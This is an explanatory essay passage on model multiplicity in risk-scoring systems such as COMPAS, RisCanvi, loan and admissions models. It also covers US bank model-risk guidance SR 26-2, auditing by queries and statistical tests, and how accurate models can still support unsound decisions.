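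### How many people it affects

The share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model varies a great deal between studies. In a set of records on defendants scored by COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much more agreement. They studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison within five years of release. They built 78 readable scoring models of similar accuracy and compared their predictions for people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.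 The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, but they tended to be wrong about the same people. Most disagreements were about people close to the cutoff between the two predictions.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements helped. They kept only models in which progress in prison could never raise a person's risk and errors fell about as often on one group as on another, which excluded many odd models that earlier studies had allowed. Their search method may also explain part of the difference. Marx and colleagues searched all competing models of a given type for one that contradicted the baseline, while Singh and Castillo examined a sample of 78. The 30% of people for whom some model gave a different prediction is therefore probably an underestimate, and it is already a large share when the prediction affects someone's liberty.

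A bank can measure how much accurate models disagree about an applicant without finding every such model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose training a few hundred models and keeping the accurate ones. An applicant's conflict ratio is the share of the kept models that disagree with the majority. If 60 of 200 kept models would refuse her, her ratio is 0.3. The highest possible ratio is 0.5, when the models split evenly.

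The extra models need different data as well as different settings. Frohnapfel and colleagues created a dataset in which half the outcomes were random, so good models should split evenly on those cases. They trained 10,000 models on identical data, and these mostly agreed even on the random cases. When they trained only 200 models, each on a fresh sample of the same records, they found most of the conflict. A bank that changed only the random starting numbers could therefore be falsely reassured. However, the researchers used a generous accuracy margin, including any model above about 68% in a test on employment data where the best model reached about 78%. This makes disagreement look more common than a stricter margin would.

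These figures describe models, but a person may make the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether the choice of model affects human decisions, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data, and the score officers saw came from one of the two at random. The two models' scores differed for 73.2% of applicants.

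Among those applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is reassuring about these officers, who also read essays and recommendation letters and never used the score as a cutoff. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error extends to a gain of about 1.1 points, so a lucky score could have improved someone's chances by about a quarter. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score also has no officer to weigh other evidence when the scores differ.

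### What to do with the disputed cases

The simplest response is for the model to abstain. If the bank lets the two models decide only when they agree, it gets 860 of 920 decisions right and leaves 80 undecided. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a person. If a loan officer decides 60 of the 80 correctly, the bank is right about 920 applicants instead of 900. If she decides only 40 correctly, the bank has paid for her time without gaining accuracy, though she may be able to give the applicants reasons. She is more likely to outperform the models if she gathers facts they lacked, such as a new employment contract.

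Another response is to combine the models, for example by letting them vote, so that one person's result depends less on one accident of training. But nobody can easily follow the reasoning of 78 models at once, and a vote of 40 to 38 is hardly a firmer basis for refusing someone than one model's prediction. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a related approach, in which developers adjust the models where they disagree until their predictions are closer, though this loses some accuracy. The paper also cites evidence that models disagree disproportionately often about people from minority groups, so leaving the disagreement unresolved would affect those people more.

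Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the competing models, following the legal principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of the accused. Single models of the same simple kind wrongly marked 43.0% of the people who stayed out of prison as likely to return, and the policy reduced this to 27.8%. However, it missed 31.1% of those who did return, up from 17.0%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, that is roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 75 more misses.

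Part of this success is specific to their data. The training records for recent years included only people who had already returned to prison, because nobody could yet be sure about the rest, so models trained on them probably exaggerated the risk. Choosing the lowest score partly corrected this. The policy's principle applies more easily to other punishments than to lending, where nobody presumes that an applicant will repay and a bad loan can also hurt the borrower.

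### Luck in human decisions

Who gets a loan has always depended partly on luck, such as which officer reviews the application. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong anyone. They reason that a lender who chooses borrowers badly fails to serve its own interests, but it has no duty to a refused applicant to make money efficiently. Refusing her because of her race would wrong her because the reason is a bad one, not because it is arbitrary. Lotteries are completely arbitrary, yet people often regard them as fair.

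Creel and Hellman allow exceptions, such as an employer that has promised to use certain criteria and a criminal court, which has a duty to be accurate. Their main worry is scale. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would repay. If their errors are independent, all five refuse about one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five refuse one in ten. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, partly by adding some randomness to the systems. Model multiplicity could help, because lenders that deliberately chose different but equally accurate models would give people a second chance.

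*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that a simple decision tree using a few cues could accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions, which suggests that the judges were following rules of thumb more than deciding at random. A rule of thumb can be a poor reason for a decision, but a defendant's lawyer can learn what it is and argue against it.

Creel and Hellman may well be right that the 80 disputed applicants have no grievance about the arbitrariness itself, but that doesn't justify the bank in refusing them. A bank that held an open lottery could truthfully tell an applicant that she had been unlucky, whereas a bank that tells her she is a bad risk is making a claim the evidence doesn't support. A bank also can't have 200 officers assess every application to see how often they differ, but it can run 200 models and find the disputed cases before it decides any of them.

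### What American bank regulators ask for

Banks have been checking the models they depend on for longer than most organisations have. From 2011 American regulators had a common standard for this, known to banks as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and want the closest checks on the models that affect the most money or the most important decisions.

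The regulators describe three parts of model validation. The first two examine the model's design and results, and the third continues for as long as the bank uses the model.

*Conceptual soundness* means that the model's design makes sense. A reviewer examines the developers' assumptions, choice of data, judgements and tests. For a loan model, this includes asking why each input should be related to repayment. The regulators accept that for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory.

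That concession is realistic, but these substitutes can miss a design fault. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, imagines a credit model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Well-dressed people tend to earn more, so the pattern may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and people can easily borrow them. A rival model trained on the same records would probably learn the same pattern, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault. An interpretability measure might show that clothes counted for a lot, but a reviewer would still have to know that they shouldn't.

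*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a bank made 2,000 loans, and the model gave each a 5% chance of default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 120. If 160 borrowers default, the bank should correct or rebuild the model. This comparison tests the model only on people who got loans.

In *ongoing monitoring*, reviewers look for changes that could make an earlier test out of date. If the bank starts lending through a shopping app, its new customers may be younger than the people in the training records, so the reviewers should check whether the predictions are still accurate.

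All of this depends on what the regulators call effective challenge, which is critical review by competent, independent people with the standing to have the model changed. A statistician who finds the 60 extra defaults is competent, but she is not independent if her pay depends on how many loans the bank makes. Even if she is independent, she lacks standing if the head of lending can ignore her report.

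Kroll would say this kind of review can make any system understandable. He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people chose its purpose and decided it was good enough, and auditors can examine those choices along with its tests and results. He is right that a bank can know a great deal about a network even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. But he also thinks a right to individual explanations does little good, and a review of the model's purpose and tests would not have told Aisha that her file contained the wrong debts.

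### The limits of the guidance

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking. How thoroughly a bank's models are challenged therefore depends largely on what the bank wants. A bank has less reason to look for people it wrongly refused than to notice loans that default, because the defaults appear in its accounts as losses, while the interest those people would have paid never appears. The guidance reflects this, since it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences.

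It also excludes generative AI, which writes text, and AI agents, which act on their own, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a model that scores loans but not a chatbot that writes an assessment of the same loan. The regulators leave banks to choose suitable controls for anything outside its scope. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and said the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

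Supervisors have begun to fill the gap through examinations. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and were judging it under existing frameworks. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), it covers purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, and includes keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

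### What an auditor can find out

A bank's own reviewers can usually see everything about a model unless the bank bought it. The Federal Reserve and its partners warn that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to validate the product. Outside auditors, journalists and regulators often have less access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model by submitting cases of their choice and seeing the outputs.

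An auditor can learn a lot by querying a model. They can submit the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed, or invent cases that have not come up yet, such as an applicant whose income has just halved. The developer doesn't have to reveal any trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat the test after every update. Cen and Alur add that the results certainly come from the system itself, whereas evidence from a developer's documents is less conclusive.

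To measure errors, the auditor also needs cases with known outcomes. Cen and Alur treat such an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption corresponds to a legal presumption. Suppose an auditor presumes that a lender treats men and women alike, and gives its model the records of 400 men and 400 women who all repaid similar loans. The model refuses 40 of the men and 60 of the women. If its true refusal rates for men and women were equal, a gap at least that large would appear in about 3% of such audits. The auditor would therefore find against the lender at the common 5% threshold but not at 1%.

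The significance threshold determines who bears the mistakes. At 5%, an auditor who tested 200 fair lenders would wrongly accuse about 10 of them. At 1%, the auditor would wrongly accuse about 2, but would also pass more unfair lenders. If the law presumed unfairness, the lender would have to supply the evidence.

As Cen and Alur acknowledge, queries alone cannot show what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or some of what a person may need to take the matter to court.

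| What the auditor has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The output for any case, and the effect of changing one entry | Where the pattern came from |
| Probabilities as well as decisions | How close each person is to the cutoff | Whether a rival model would put them on the other side |
| Training data | Who is missing, what the model was trained to predict, and how many people similar models disagree about | Why the developers chose this version |
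| The model's weights | Whether this is the model that the records describe | Usually, what the weights mean for a borrower |
| Developers and their documents | The purpose, the rejected alternatives and any objections | Whether the account is complete |

An auditor who can only query one model cannot tell how many equally accurate models would have given different answers. To build those models, the auditor would need the training data or similar data of their own. Companies often resist such requests by citing trade secrets, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can be partial. In their view, a company can usually reveal the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices without harming innovation, even if nobody can explain the model's individual outputs. It can also disclose more to a regulator than to the public.

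Model multiplicity lets a developer cheat even while disclosing a good deal to auditors. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a developer who trains many plausible models and picks one that gives a particular person the desired result. Suppose an official wants a friend's application to succeed, and 30% of the competing models would approve it. The chance that at least one of ten models does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The official then gives the auditors an accurate model with genuine data and a genuine training record, and they could detect the cheating only from the nine discarded models.

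The same paper describes a cruder method, in which the developer alters a finished model's weights so that one person's result changes and everyone else's stays the same. An auditor with the data and the exact training settings might catch this by retraining the model. Retraining would not expose the official who chose among ten honest runs. A bank could prevent that kind of selection by fixing the training procedure before anyone applies and letting an outsider choose the random starting numbers.

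### A sound model and an unsound decision

A model can pass all of these checks and still lead to a bad decision. The Federal Reserve and its partners warn that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused". Suppose a bank's model accurately estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and the bank rejects anyone above 5%. The model gives one applicant a 3% chance. The bank then starts offering five-year loans and approves him for one based on the same 3%. If his risk stays the same each year, the chance that he defaults within five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The bank should have refused him under its own rule, and no test of the model on one-year loans would have revealed the mistake.

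The university that Lee and colleagues studied could easily have done this without any new product. Its models predicted fairly well which applicants past admissions officers would have accepted, and the university used the scores to help officers decide which applications to read first. If it had instead rejected the lower-scoring half unread, it would have treated a prediction of its own past choices as a judgement of merit and ignored the recommendation letters, which the models never used. Many results would also have depended on which of the two models it had installed, since they disagreed most about applicants in the middle.

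A decision can also be well argued when the model behind it is poor. In Singh and Castillo's test, the version of RisCanvi in use was right about 71.5% of people. Only 29% of them returned to prison, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 71%. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of those who did return. Based on its error rates, about 27% of the people it did not flag returned to prison, hardly fewer than the 29% overall.

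Prison staff use RisCanvi to support their own evaluations. Suppose it rates a prisoner as low risk and he applies for early release. A psychologist and a social worker oppose his application because he has sent his former wife three threatening letters in the past month, and the prison has copies. The rules treat threats to a victim as a ground for refusal. The staff's argument passes the audit of a single decision because none of its premises comes from RisCanvi, so they could defend it to the prisoner or a judge whatever the system's error rate. If the next applicant's file contains little besides a low-risk rating, the staff will have almost no evidence that he is safer than anyone else.
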